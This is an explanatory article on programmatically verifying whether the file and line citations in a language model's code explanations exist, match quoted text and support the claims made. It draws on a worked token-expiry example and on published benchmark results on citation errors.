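# Checking by program whether the file and line citations in a model's explanation support its claims

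## What does it mean for a cited line to support a claim?

A large language model can explain source code, such as what a function does or where a system checks a password. The explanation often includes *citations*, which point to places in the code as evidence. For example, `auth/session.py:16-17` refers to lines 16 and 17 of the file `session.py` in the folder `auth`. A citation can be faulty because the file doesn't exist, the lines are irrelevant, or the model misread them. An ordinary program can find some of these faults by extracting each citation from the finished answer, looking it up in the source, and rejecting it if it breaks a fixed rule. This is called *deterministic post-processing* because it runs after the answer is finished and always gives the same answer the same verdict. It is harder for the program to detect that the cited code doesn't support the claim, because looking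 up a line does not reveal what it means.

### Repositories, commits and line ranges

Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a *repository*, usually with software called Git. A *commit* is a saved record of all the project's files at one moment. Its name is a string of 40 characters computed from its contents, so changing the contents would change the name.

Citations need that fixed name because line numbers change. Adding one import statement at the top of `session.py` turns the old line 16 into line 17. An ordinary link on GitHub, a site where many projects store their repositories, leads to the newest version of a file on a branch (a line of development), so GitHub's *Getting permanent links to files* recommends putting a commit's identifier in the link instead. *Creating a permanent link to a code snippet* explains how to link to a single line or a range of lines in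 the same way.

The *snapshot* is the exact version of the source that a program checks a citation against. It is usually a commit. But a coding agent (a model that opens and edits files by itself) may cite changes that nobody has committed yet. Git's glossary calls files with such changes "dirty", and a checker needs its own saved copy of them.

Two programs can interpret the same line range differently. The international standard for software identifiers, SWHID (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines line ranges in its clause *Qualified identifiers*. Numbering starts at 1, and the range includes both its first and last lines, so `lines=9-15` covers seven lines. Many programming languages count from 0 and leave out the end, and a script that used this convention would read 16-17 as line 17 alone. According to the standard, line numbers mean little for binary files or files with unusual line endings, so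 it provides byte ranges for those.

In the starter prompt for its coding agent, published in the *Codex Prompting Guide*, OpenAI asks for code-review findings with file and line references. It accepts forms such as `src/app.ts:42` and `#L10` but forbids ranges, so readers have to work out where the evidence ends from a citation that only shows where it starts.

### Why a reader wants them

Without a citation, a reader who doubts an explanation has to search the project. Arafat (2025), who built a system that answers questions about Python code with cited line ranges, puts the time for a manual keyword search at 5 to 8 minutes per question, across 15 to 40 files. Trusting the explanation without checking it is risky. *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark of questions taken from real GitHub discussions, found a persistent gap in leading models between how fluently they explain a repository and how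 well the evidence supports what they say.

It is less clear how much citations help people notice a wrong answer. The best experiment tested general knowledge, not code. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model, some right and some wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. People agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time when they had neither, 82.8% with an explanation alone, 68.2% with sources alone and 76.9% with both. Having both is closest to reading an explanation of code with citations in it, and adding sources to the explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six points.

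Part of the reason may be that people rarely checked the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one. When the model's answer was wrong, participants got the question right in 37.0% of the cases where they clicked a source and 24.2% of the cases where they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, however, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The sources in the experiment were all real and relevant to the question. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which could mislead them if a model invented file names. A program can at least open every citation, which most readers don't do.

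### An example

Take a web application in which each logged-in user holds a *token*, a string that the browser sends along to show who is asking. The file `auth/session.py`, invented for illustration, has 40 lines. Lines 12 to 18 define a function that tests whether a token is still good:

```
12  def is_valid(token):
13      record = sessions.get(token)
14      if record is None:
15          return False
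16      if record.expires_at < now():
17          log.warning("session token has expired")
18      return True
```

The function fetches the stored record for the token and returns False if there is none. It then compares the expiry time with the current time. If the token has expired, the function logs a warning and continues to line 18, where it returns True. The programmer presumably forgot to put `return False` after the warning.

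Suppose a model explains this application and writes that "expired tokens are rejected". The claim is false, but it fits the function's name, and a reader who glances at the comparison in line 16 will probably believe it. Here are four citations the model might give for the claim.

| Citation | Do the file and lines exist? | Do they bear on expiry? | Do they show the claim to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
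| `auth/validator.py:16-17` | No, there is no such file | – | – |
| `auth/session.py:80-81` | No, the file ends at line 40 | – | – |
| `auth/session.py:13` | Yes | No | No |
| `auth/session.py:16-17` | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two have close counterparts in practice. Arafat asked models questions about real repositories without giving them access to the code. ChatGPT cited a file `auth/validator.py` that did not exist, and Code Llama cited lines 800 to 850 of a 664-line file.

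### Eight properties of a citation

The table covers three properties of a citation, but one can ask for more than that. In rough order of difficulty:

1. It *parses*: a program can extract a path and line numbers from the text of the answer.
2. It *exists*: the snapshot contains that file and those lines. A test for this is a *location check*.
3. The cited lines were in the model's input, either because someone supplied them or because the model opened the file. A test for this is a *context check*.
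4. Any words that the model quotes occur at the place it cites. A test for this is a *text check*.
5. It is *relevant*: the lines bear on what the sentence is about.
6. It *supports* the claim: the lines, read correctly, show the claim to be true.
7. It is *complete*: the citations together cover all the code on which the claim depends.
8. It is *faithful*: the model relied on those lines in reaching its answer.

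A program can decide the first four by lookup, without anyone having to understand the code. It needs the answer, the snapshot and, for the context check, a record of what went into the model. Relevance, support and completeness depend on what the code does and what the sentence means. Faithfulness depends on how the model arrived at the sentence, which neither the code nor the answer records.

A citation can satisfy a later item in the list without satisfying the earlier ones. A model may have learned a popular library during training and cite a real line of it without having opened the file. The cited line then exists but fails the context check. The opposite happens when an agent reads a file, deletes half of it and then cites a deleted line, which passes the context check but no longer exists. A text check cannot be applied to a citation that quotes nothing.

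### From a matching quotation to a supported claim

A quotation can match its source word for word and still not support the claim. In `session.py`, the model could quote `if record.expires_at < now():` exactly, with the right line number, and its claim would still be false. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which evaluates the quotations that models attach to clinical statements, measures accuracy and support separately. The first measure is the share of citations whose quotation occurs in the cited section, allowing for omissions and small formatting differences. The second is the share of sentences with at least one such quotation that are fully supported by their quotations. The third and strictest is the share of all claim-making sentences that pass both tests. Because the second measure leaves out sentences without a matching quotation, a model that quotes rarely but well will score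 high on it and low on the third.

The same gap opens between existence and relevance. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, audited a system that looks for security flaws in C and C++ functions, names the guilty line and explains the flaw. They state the point as a formula,

$$\text{resident}(\ell^*, f) \not\Rightarrow \text{correct}(\ell^*),$$

where $f$ is the function, $\ell^*$ is the line that the system names, and *resident* means that the line occurs in the function. Their system shows why it needs saying. The model that generated the suspect line produced text matching no line of the source in 90.83% of cases, so a further step replaced each generated line with the most similar real one. From then on every named line existed, by construction. The best version of that step picked the annotated flaw in 83.79% of cases, which leaves about one case in six where the system pointed to real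 code that was not the flaw.

A program can estimate whether a cited line is relevant to a claim by comparing their words, but word overlap is rather weak evidence of support. The word "expired" in the claim resembles `expires_at` in line 16 and nothing in line 13, so a rule that compares words would sort these two citations correctly. The rule would fail if the model wrote "stale sessions" instead, and it would accept any line with the word "expired" in a comment.

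The standard definition of support comes from work on ordinary prose. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a sentence $s$ as attributable to $P$, the parts of a body of documents that a system supplies as its source, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$, $s$". In the example, this becomes "According to lines 16 and 17 of `auth/session.py`, expired tokens are rejected". A hearer who can read Python would not affirm this, because the lines show a warning and no rejection.

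The test only works on a sentence that can stand alone. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the reply "he was 25 years old", which must be expanded into a statement about George Harrison's age when a certain album came out before anyone can compare it with a source. Statements about code are often just as incomplete. "Expired tokens are rejected" leaves out what rejects them. Some other function might call `is_valid` and then test the expiry time again, in which case the application would reject expired tokens even though `is_valid` returns True. The full claim in the example is that, at this commit, `is_valid(token)` returns False whenever the token's record has expired. Rashkin and colleagues also evaluate each sentence relative to a time; for code, the snapshot takes the place of the time.

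Code is easier than prose in one respect, because the function's own instructions are the fact in question, so lines that really show a claim about what it does also make that claim true. Rashkin and colleagues set aside whether the source is right, since an encyclopedia can support a sentence and still be mistaken. Comments are the exception in code. If someone had written "returns False for expired tokens" above line 12, a reader could affirm the sentence according to that comment, but `is_valid` would still return True. A comment records what a programmer intended or once believed rather than showing what the code does, so it does not support the claim by the definition in the list above.

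Whether cited lines support a claim also depends on what the claim says. Lines 16 and 17 don't support "expired tokens are rejected", but they clearly support "`is_valid` logs a warning when a token has expired". Line 13 is irrelevant to expiry but fully supports the claim that the function looks the token up in `sessions`. A location check gives the same result in all these cases because it doesn't use the text of the claim.

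Under this definition, a check can make two kinds of error. It can reject a sound citation (a *false alarm*) or accept a faulty one (a *miss*). Judged by support, a location check run on the table catches two faulty citations and misses two. To catch the other two, a checker must compare the sentence with the code. The checker can be a person, a *model judge* (a second language model asked whether the cited text supports the claim) or, for some claims, a program that runs the function on an expired token and checks the result.

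### Completeness and faithfulness

Lines 16 and 17 do not refute the claim either. They show a comparison and a warning, but line 18 determines whether the function accepts the token. If line 18 were `return record.expires_at >= now()`, the function would reject expired tokens and the claim would be true, even with lines 16 and 17 unchanged. A reader therefore needs lines 16 to 18 to decide whether the claim is true.

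Often the missing line is in another file. Arafat classified 180 questions about Python repositories and found that 112 needed code from more than one file for a full answer. In one failure Arafat describes, the model Mistral cited the code that routes web requests but not the file defining the errors that this code raises. Arafat says a mechanical check would have caught this. That seems to overstate what the check can do, because it tests whether each cited range overlaps the code that the system retrieved and so can't detect a missing citation.

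Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. If the model has a document stating the answer, it may take "Berlin" from that document and cite it, or it may produce the answer from its training and then look for a document that agrees, and the output is the same either way. For a citation to be faithful, the paper requires that the document was among those the model retrieved, that it supports the statement, and that it causally influenced the statement.

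With code, it is useful to separate whether the cited lines influenced a claim from whether they support it, because either can happen without the other. A model might read lines 16 and 17 of `session.py`, mistake the warning for a rejection, and report that the function rejects expired tokens. The lines it cites influenced this claim but do not support it. Another model might assume that any function called `is_valid` rejects expired tokens, search the file for "expires", and cite the match on line 16 along with the two lines below it. If the programmer had remembered to put `return False` on line 18, the second model's claim would be true and its citation would support it, but the model would have written the same sentence without that line.

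## How often do models cite the wrong place, and why?

No published study gives a single error rate for the code citations of current models, partly because "the wrong place" can mean a path that doesn't exist, a line number that is off by one, or real code that has little to do with the claim. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models which can read the source usually cite real lines, and that their more common mistake is in choosing which lines matter. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others of their generation. There seem to be no comparable results yet for the flagship models of late 2026.

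### Coding agents looking for security flaws

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurement in *VulContextBench*. They collected 111 commits that had each introduced a security flaw into a real project, and asked seven models, working as agents, to judge whether each commit introduced a flaw. Each agent received a snapshot of the project and the commit's changes, and could open any file. It then submitted a verdict, an explanation and a list of citations, each with a file path, a first and last line, and a short justification. An annotator had marked the code that establishes each flaw, 464 blocks in all, for comparison with the agents' citations. The annotator worked from drafts by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which may have given those two models a slight advantage.

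| Model | Cited files that contain marked code | Cited code inside marked blocks | Marked code the agent opened | Marked code the agent cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 47.7% | 73.1% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.7% | 53.1% | 80.8% | 33.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 48.1% | 92.4% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.3% | 51.4% | 90.7% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5% | 69.8% | 81.4% | 13.6% |
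| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 53.6% | 35.0% | 86.3% | 12.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.7% | 27.8% | 76.1% | 8.9% |

For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly half of the cited code lay inside the marked blocks. The rest is not all error, because an explanation can usefully cite code that isn't needed to establish the flaw. The marks are good but imperfect. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of samples when Li and colleagues gave it only a commit's changes, and in 75.1% when they added the marked code.

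Omission was the bigger problem. Every model opened at least 73% of the marked code, but none cited more than about 36% of it. Miscounting can't explain much of this, since the agents could display the source with line numbers and were told to check each range against them. Correct verdicts didn't guarantee full evidence either. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 74.8% of the commits correctly but cited 13.6% of the marked code.

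Many citations also described the code wrongly. Each one had to state the role of the cited lines, such as the place where the flaw causes harm or a definition elsewhere that the changed code depends on. The agents gave a different role from the annotator's for about half of the supporting blocks they cited, and a check of location alone would accept all of these citations.

### Near misses

In bug fixing, too, models sometimes find the right region but not the right lines. *BLAgent* (2026) describes a system that locates a bug before a second program tries to repair it. In 26.6% of the failures, the model had found the faulty function but not the statement to change. Some of the line numbers were unrelated to the bug. In a case from the web framework Flask, the real fix changed several methods, but the model pointed only to lines 1021 to 1034, inside one of them.

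The number of citations counted as wrong also depends on how strictly the checker compares line numbers. *CTE-Bench* (2026) includes a small test in which a model sees a program before and after an edit and names the changed line. Over 49 edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the exact line 54.8% of the time and came within one line 91.2% of the time, so it was off by exactly one line in more than a third of cases. A person who follows such a citation will see the change at once, but a program that requires an exact match will reject it. Weaker models still did poorly when allowed an error of one line. DeepSeek V4-Flash rose only from 7.4% to 19.9%, and Kimi K2.5 from 7.3% to 16.4%. The benchmark doesn't allow an error of two lines, because some of the possible edits were only a few lines apart.

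### Benchmarks that reward citations without opening them

Benchmarks of questions about whole repositories don't provide error rates for citations. The answers contain many file and function names, but the scores don't measure whether the cited lines are right.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 528 questions that an agent can answer from the code of ten Python projects. A model judge, GPT-5.4, gives each answer up to five points apiece for accuracy, completeness and *specificity*, which means referring to particular files, functions, classes or code patterns. The judge receives the question, a reference answer, a list of points to cover and the agent's answer, but not the cited code. An invented file name can therefore earn points for specificity, although the answer may lose points for accuracy if the name contradicts the reference answer.

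Specificity hardly distinguishes between agents, since every model with access to a repository averaged at least 4.78 points out of 5. It makes up a third of the total, so it adds about 0.32 to each model's score on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the citations are sound. Zhang and colleagues run a mechanical check only on the reference answers. A program confirms that the key files exist and prompts the model again if one is missing.

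*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) requires file paths and line numbers in the answers to 260 questions about 26 less popular projects. A model judge scores each answer for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. None of the five scores is for citations, though the judge might detect a line number that differs from one in the reference answer. Lyu and colleagues also use these five qualities as the reward when they train a small model, so a wrong line number does not directly lower the reward.

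Hu and Xing (2026), in *RepoEviAgent*, built RepoEviQA, a set of 334 tasks across five programming languages with stricter scoring. An answer succeeds only if a model judge finds that it meets every mandatory criterion. The criteria can include facts and implementation details, so an answer that describes the wrong function will probably fail. The judge still compares the answer with the criteria, not with the cited lines.

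This leaves the effect of better citation methods unmeasured. In *DeepRepoQA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that collects short quotations from the code with their exact files and line ranges. They evaluated it on SWE-QA, an older benchmark that scores the same five qualities as SWE-QA-Pro. The agent scored up to 7.08 points higher than a rival, but this doesn't show whether its line ranges were right.

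### Right answers with wrong sources in documents

Research on PDF documents has measured answers and cited locations together. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested 20 models, the newest from early 2026, on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. For each piece of evidence, a model had to give a page number and the coordinates of a box around a paragraph, table or figure.

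Their strict score counts a response only if both the answer and the evidence are good. A model judge must give the answer at least four points out of five, and either the boxes must match at least 60% of the essential evidence or the judge must give their relevance at least four points. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 on answers alone and 59.0 on the strict score. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less, from 86.1 to 76.0, and Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 85.9 to 17.5. The best open-weight model scored 22.5 on the strict score. These drops don't measure the share of answers with a bad citation, because the answer score is an average of points and the strict score is the percentage of questions passed.

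In one example, a user asked for the hourly rates of two kinds of specialist if a contract were extended for five more years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but cited a price table with different figures. Of the failures that Ma and colleagues analysed, 35% to 52% were citations of the wrong page or element, 1% to 5% were imprecise boxes, and the rest were wrong answers.

The rates don't carry over to code, because drawing a box on a page image is a different task from naming a line. But models can also give a correct answer and cite the wrong place when they work on code. *RepoDebug* (2025), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, reports models that stated the wrong line number for an error and still applied the correct fix.

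### Counting lines

One explanation for such cases is that source files don't contain line numbers. Editors display them, but a program that passes the raw text to a model usually doesn't add them, so the model has to work out the number itself. The models that Arafat tested without access to the code had no lines to count, so they could only guess.

Models seem to be poor at counting lines. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) reports that models often give inaccurate line numbers for faults in programs, and attributes this to their weak handling of numbers. In its preliminary experiments, the results were often poor even when every line had its number printed in front, so missing numbers can't be the only cause. Its system therefore asks the model to mark the faulty lines in a copy of the program. Because models add blank lines and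 comments as they copy, an ordinary program then looks for each marked line in the original, starting at the same line number and searching up and down. Counting probably gets worse as files get longer, but experiments that vary only file length seem to be lacking.

Research on documents gives better evidence that the required format causes errors. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) reused 719 of the CiteVQA questions with six open models. The models either gave coordinates, as before, or quoted their evidence word for word, and a search program then looked for the matching region. The models found at most 8.1% of the essential evidence when they gave coordinates, and between 25.9% and 46.9% when they quoted. The share of correct answers with inadequate evidence fell from 82–97% with coordinates to 39–65%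 with quotations.

Some of that gain came from the search program. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, it found 23% to 29% of the evidence. Adding the quotations raised this by less than three percentage points for two of the six models and by 7 to 19 points for the other four. So models often can identify a passage that they can't locate by coordinates, though not as reliably as the headline figures suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% of the essential evidence using coordinates in CiteVQA's single-document questions, so the difficulty isn't inherent in coordinates.

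### Counting from the wrong starting point

A model can also count correctly from the wrong line. Suppose a search tool shows it only the function `is_valid`, lines 12 to 18 of `auth/session.py`, without numbers. The comparison with the expiry time is the fifth line of this excerpt, so a model that counts from the top of what it sees will cite `auth/session.py:5-6` instead of 16-17. Lines 5 and 6 exist, and a location check accepts them. If the excerpt starts at line $s$ of the file, the relation is

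$$\text{line in file} = \text{line in excerpt} + s - 1,$$

which gives $5 + 12 - 1 = 16$. A program with a record of the excerpt could make this correction, but it would first have to know that the model had counted from the excerpt's first line.

*CTE-Bench* accidentally created a small version of this problem. In its first trial, the source text began with a blank line, so a model that counted the first visible line of code as line 1 was off by one. *CTE-Bench* then removed the blank line and displayed explicit line numbers.

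### Older versions and later edits

A model may have seen an older version of a popular project during training and cite the line where a function used to be. Models do remember such projects, since Lyu and colleagues had to discard questions that strong models answered well without opening the repository. But a model can remember what a function does without remembering its line number, and their tests didn't measure whether memory produces outdated citations.

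An agent can also pick up outdated locations from notes. Many projects contain *context files*, which describe the code for coding agents and often list paths. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined 41,090 such paths in 3,227 projects, and its checking program failed to find 2,182 of them, or 5.3%. Of these, 445 had existed at some point while the context file mentioned them. The other 1,737 had not, but many of them weren't errors, because the program had also picked up text that wasn't meant as a path in the repository. By the study's estimate, about 98% of the paths point to real code, so fewer than half of the program's rejections were real errors. Rejecting every path that a lookup can't find could therefore produce many false alarms.

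Finally, an agent can make its own citations outdated by editing a file after reading it. Suppose it reads `session.py`, adds two import statements at the top, and then cites lines 16 and 17 from its earlier reading. Those lines are now `if record is None:` and `return False`. The claim that expired tokens are rejected is still false, but a reader who follows the citation now finds a rejection there and may be more likely to believe the claim. How often this happens is unknown.

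### Adding numbers and labels to the input

An obvious remedy is to print the line number in front of each line. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested this on C++ changes with Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. The share of review comments with a valid line was 90.5% without line positions, 92.7% with a separate list of positions, and 91.1% with a number on every line. The differences are small, and "valid" here doesn't mean correct. The paper's summary credits numbers on every line with the highest rate, although the separate list did better in the paper's results.

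Numbering every line seemed to make more difference to finding bugs. Three reviewing models, with a fourth merging their comments, caught 17.8% of the known serious bugs both without line positions and with the separate list, but 31.1% with a number on every line. The test set was small, however. The percentages that Lu and colleagues report for single runs are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 cases, so the improvement amounts to about six bugs.

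Can Bölük, a security researcher writing as _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, added a short label to each line as well as its number. A program computes the label from the line's content, so that line 16 of the example might appear as

```
16:c4|      if record.expires_at < now():
```

To change line 16, the model refers to its label, `16:c4`. If the line has changed since the model read it, the label normally won't match, and the program rejects the edit. Bölük tested 16 models on 180 small bugs planted in files from React, a library for building web pages, with three runs per bug. For most models, labels worked as well as or better than the common method of repeating the old text exactly. Grok Code Fast 1, a weak model, fixed 6.7% of bugs with a third format, a patch, and 68.3% with labels.

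This experiment measured edits, and no one has tested whether labels would also improve the citations in explanations. Labels would at least let a checker detect many of the citations that point to the wrong line because an edit moved the code, which a line number alone can't do. The checker would still miss some, because the labels in Bölük's examples have only two hexadecimal digits, so a different line would have the same label by chance about once in 256 times.

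## How does a program extract a citation and match it to the source?

The program has to turn a few characters of the model's answer into a file and a range of lines, and then look them up. The lookup is easy. Most of the trouble comes earlier, because models write the same location in many ways and a project can contain several files with the same name. In outline, the procedure is:

```
for each citation in the answer:
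    read its path, line ranges and quoted text (if any)
        cannot read them               -> record "unreadable"
    find the files in the snapshot that match the path
        none                           -> record "no such file"
        more than one                  -> record "ambiguous file"
    split the file into lines and call their number n
    for each range from start to end:
        not 1 <= start <= end <= n     -> record "no such lines"
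        fetch lines start to end
        quoted text differs from them  -> record "text differs"
        otherwise                      -> record "found"
```

When a check fails, the program records the reason and moves on to the next range or citation. Whoever deals with the failure needs to know, for example, whether the model invented a file or cited a range that runs one line too far. Some checkers add a final test. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, for instance, requires the cited range to overlap the code that the system retrieved.

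### Reading paths and line numbers

If the model writes every citation in the form `auth/session.py:16-17`, a short search pattern (a *regular expression*) can find them:

```
([\w./-]+\.\w+):(\d+)(?:-(\d+))?
```

The program matches a path that ends in a dot and an extension, then a colon and a number, and optionally a hyphen and a second number. Without a second number, the range starts and ends on the same line.

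This pattern matches some text that isn't a citation and misses all or part of some real citations. The web address `example.com:443` fits it, so the program would look for a file named `example.com` and raise a false alarm. The program would never check `Makefile:12`, a valid citation, because the filename has no extension. If the model writes a dash instead of a hyphen in "16–17", the pattern picks up line 16 and silently drops line 17.

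A program can extract citations more easily when they are marked off from the surrounding text. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* puts each one in square brackets, as in `[routing/map.py:498-512]`. The agents in VulContextBench submitted the path, first line and last line as separate fields, so no extraction was needed.

Citations in ordinary prose need more rules. "Lines 16 to 17" is a range, but "lines 13 and 17" names two separate lines, and a program that read it as 13–17 would add three lines the model never cited. "Line 16 makes the comparison" doesn't name a file. The program can assume the model means the last file it mentioned, but it should record that assumption. Requiring the model to use one fixed citation format is probably better than continuing to add patterns.

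Models don't always follow the citation format they are given. Feldman's *Link to cited code blocks* added a citation parser to Zed, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Zed's instructions tell the model to begin every code block with a path and line range in the form `path/to/Something.blah#L123-456`. The parser also accepts a missing, lowercase or repeated "L", a column number after the line number, and a programming language's name before the path. It removes the language's name by discarding everything before the last space, so it would also shorten the path in `my project/session.py#L5` to `project/session.py`.

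Zed's format allows one range per block, and the parser misreads a header that contains two. Given `auth/session.py#L12-13,L16-17`, it removes the Ls and splits the rest at the hyphens into `12`, `13,16` and `17`. The middle piece isn't a number, so the parser skips it and returns the range 12–17, which includes two lines the model didn't cite. Given `#L13,L16-17`, it returns line 17 alone. All these lines exist, so a location check would accept both results. A safer parser splits at the commas first, treats each range as a separate citation, and records "unreadable" if anything is left over.

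### Finding the file

The program should first look for the path exactly as the model wrote it. If that fails, it can undo some common variations:

- a leading `./`, or Windows backslashes in place of slashes
- `%20` for a space, copied from a web link
- the project's location on somebody's disk, as in `/home/ana/shop/auth/session.py`
- the `a/` or `b/` that Git puts in front of paths when it displays changes

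The program has to try the exact path first because a project may have a folder named `a`. It should refuse to open a path like `../secrets.txt`, which leads outside the project.

The checker should get its list of files from the commit, for instance with `git ls-tree -r --name-only`, and not from its own disk. Macs and Windows computers usually treat `Auth/Session.py` and `auth/session.py` as the same file, so a checker that tried to open the path on such a machine would accept a spelling that fails on Linux.

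Models often shorten a path to its last part, such as `session.py`. The program can then collect every file whose path ends that way. If `auth/session.py` is the only match, the citation is clear enough. If `db/session.py` also matches, the program can check whether the explanation quotes text that occurs in only one of the files. If there is no such quotation, it should report "ambiguous file". Choosing whichever file is long enough to contain the cited lines is less reliable, because every extra candidate gives a wrong citation another chance to pass.

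Looking for similar names can also match an invented path to a real but irrelevant file. The invented path `auth/validator.py` matches nothing in the example project. But if the project had a `forms/validator.py`, which checks what users type into web forms, a program that fell back on the file name alone would find it and accept the citation to lines 16 and 17. The program should therefore keep the folders the model gave and match only paths that end in `auth/validator.py`.

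Zed instructs the model to write a placeholder path, such as `/dev/null/example.md`, above code that comes from no file in the project. Feldman explains in a comment in *Code block evals* that the model otherwise consistently failed to use code citations. A checker for Zed's format has to recognise this placeholder, or it will report a missing file for every piece of code that the model wrote itself.

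### Fixing the snapshot

A citation that includes the commit's name can be looked up years later. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, did this on a large scale. They surveyed public software for automating research, and a coding agent wrote an evidence card for each of 141 repositories. The cards cite code in the form `owner/repo@sha:path:line`, where `sha` is the commit's name. A program then fetched all 3,547 references at their commits:

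| Result | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a line of source | 3,306 | 93.2% |
| Named a file but no line | 132 | 3.7% |
| Path did not exist at that commit | 102 | 2.9% |
| Line was past the end of the file | 7 | 0.2% |

People reviewed the cards, so the agent's own error rate may have been higher. Wrong paths were about fifteen times as common as impossible line numbers, but in 27 of the 102 cases the agent was trying to cite a real source that this format can't express (a commit's message, its date or a notebook cell). A checker that recorded only "no such file" would hide the fact that the agent had no correct way to write these citations.

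Only 230 of the references appeared next to the claim they supported, and the other 3,317 were in a list for the whole card. A program can look up a listed reference, but it can't determine which sentence the reference is evidence for.

When line numbers change after the model has read a file, the program should check the citation against the version that the model read. It can then work out where the same lines are now:

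$$\text{new line} = \text{old line} + \text{lines added above it} - \text{lines removed above it}.$$

If someone adds two import statements at the top of `session.py`, the comparison and the warning move from lines 16–17 to lines 18–19. The formula works only if the edit didn't change the cited lines. If it did, the program should report the change instead of a new line number.

An agent that edits files as it works is harder to check, because its citations may refer to different versions of a file. The program can correct outdated line numbers if it has a saved copy of each file as the agent saw it. If it has only the final version, it can't tell from the line numbers that a citation is outdated.

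### Testing the range

The condition $1 \le \text{start} \le \text{end} \le n$ rules out line 0, reversed ranges such as 17-16, and lines past the end of the file. The program still has to calculate $n$ correctly. Most source files end with a newline character, so splitting a 40-line file at its newlines usually produces 41 pieces, the last one empty, and a program that counts all the pieces as lines will accept a citation to line 41. Python's `splitlines` function avoids this mistake but also starts a new line at certain rare control characters, which many editors don't. After such a character, its line numbers differ from the ones those editors show.

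Here are the results for the four citations to the claim that expired tokens are rejected:

| Citation | Matching files | Range test | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `auth/validator.py:16-17` | 0 | – | no such file |
| `auth/session.py:80-81` | 1 | fails, because $81 > 40$ | no such lines |
| `auth/session.py:13` | 1 | $1 \le 13 \le 13 \le 40$ | found |
| `auth/session.py:16-17` | 1 | $1 \le 16 \le 17 \le 40$ | found |

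The program should record a separate result for each range in a citation. If `auth/session.py` ends before line 80, then `auth/session.py:16-17,80-81` should get "found" for the first range and "no such lines" for the second. A single result for the whole citation would either discard good evidence or hide the error.

### Exact quotations

Quoted text lets the program catch errors that the range test can't. For example, a model that counted lines from the top of an excerpt might cite lines 5–6 and quote `if record.expires_at < now():`. The program will find that the quoted code isn't on those lines. It can then search the rest of the file and, if the quotation occurs exactly once, report that it is on line 16.

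The strictest test is whether the quotation occurs, character for character, in the cited lines. The program should search only those lines, because a short quotation like `return False` may appear in dozens of places in the file. It should also require whole lines. Otherwise, a model could quote only `record.revoked` from the line `if not record.revoked:`, and the quotation would match exactly despite leaving out the "not".

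An exact test will reject some citations whose location is right, because models make mistakes when they copy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to explain a snippet from a Python project and then reproduce it exactly. Among three small open models, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 54% of cases, another in 80%, and Ministral-8B in 96%. The wording of the instruction also affected the results, with Qwen3-8B scoring 71% on one paraphrase and 90% on another. The two main errors were putting a plausible but wrong word in the middle of the passage and continuing to copy after the passage should have ended.

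A text check would reject a smaller share of quotations than these figures imply. When a model copies too far, the extra text still occurs in the source, so a search of the whole file would accept the quotation. Only a comparison with the cited lines would reveal the extra text. Leading models probably copy code better than these three. The paper's headline result for a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is 56% on contracts, but that task also involved choosing the right clauses and putting them into a structured format.

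### Ignoring spaces and indentation

Checkers usually *normalise* both texts before comparing them, removing differences that shouldn't count. *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model*, by the legal software company Vaquill, describes a typical routine for prose, which aims to remove differences introduced by typesetting while keeping what the author wrote. It converts variant forms of characters to a standard form, replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones, reduces each run of spaces to one, and changes capitals to lowercase.

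By that principle, code needs a different routine, because programmers choose their capitals and much of their spacing. In many languages `Session` and `session` are different names, often for a type and a variable. A program that ignored capitals could match a quotation about one to a line about the other.

Indentation is a harder case. The test for code citations in Zed's evaluation suite, a set of trial tasks for the editor's agent, shows why. Zed's *code_block_citations.rs* opens a fixed commit of Zed's own source and asks the agent to show certain methods from the file `assistant_tool.rs`, each in a separate block with a path and range above it. For each block, the program

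1. checks that the header contains a slash, as a path should
2. reads the path and range, finds the file in the project and opens it
3. tests whether the code in the block occurs anywhere in the file
4. tests whether it is the same as the cited lines.

Keeping the last two tests separate is useful because invented code fails both, while real code with the wrong line numbers passes the search of the file and fails only the comparison with the cited lines. However, if the parser can't read the range, perhaps because of a dash, the program skips that comparison instead of reporting a fault.

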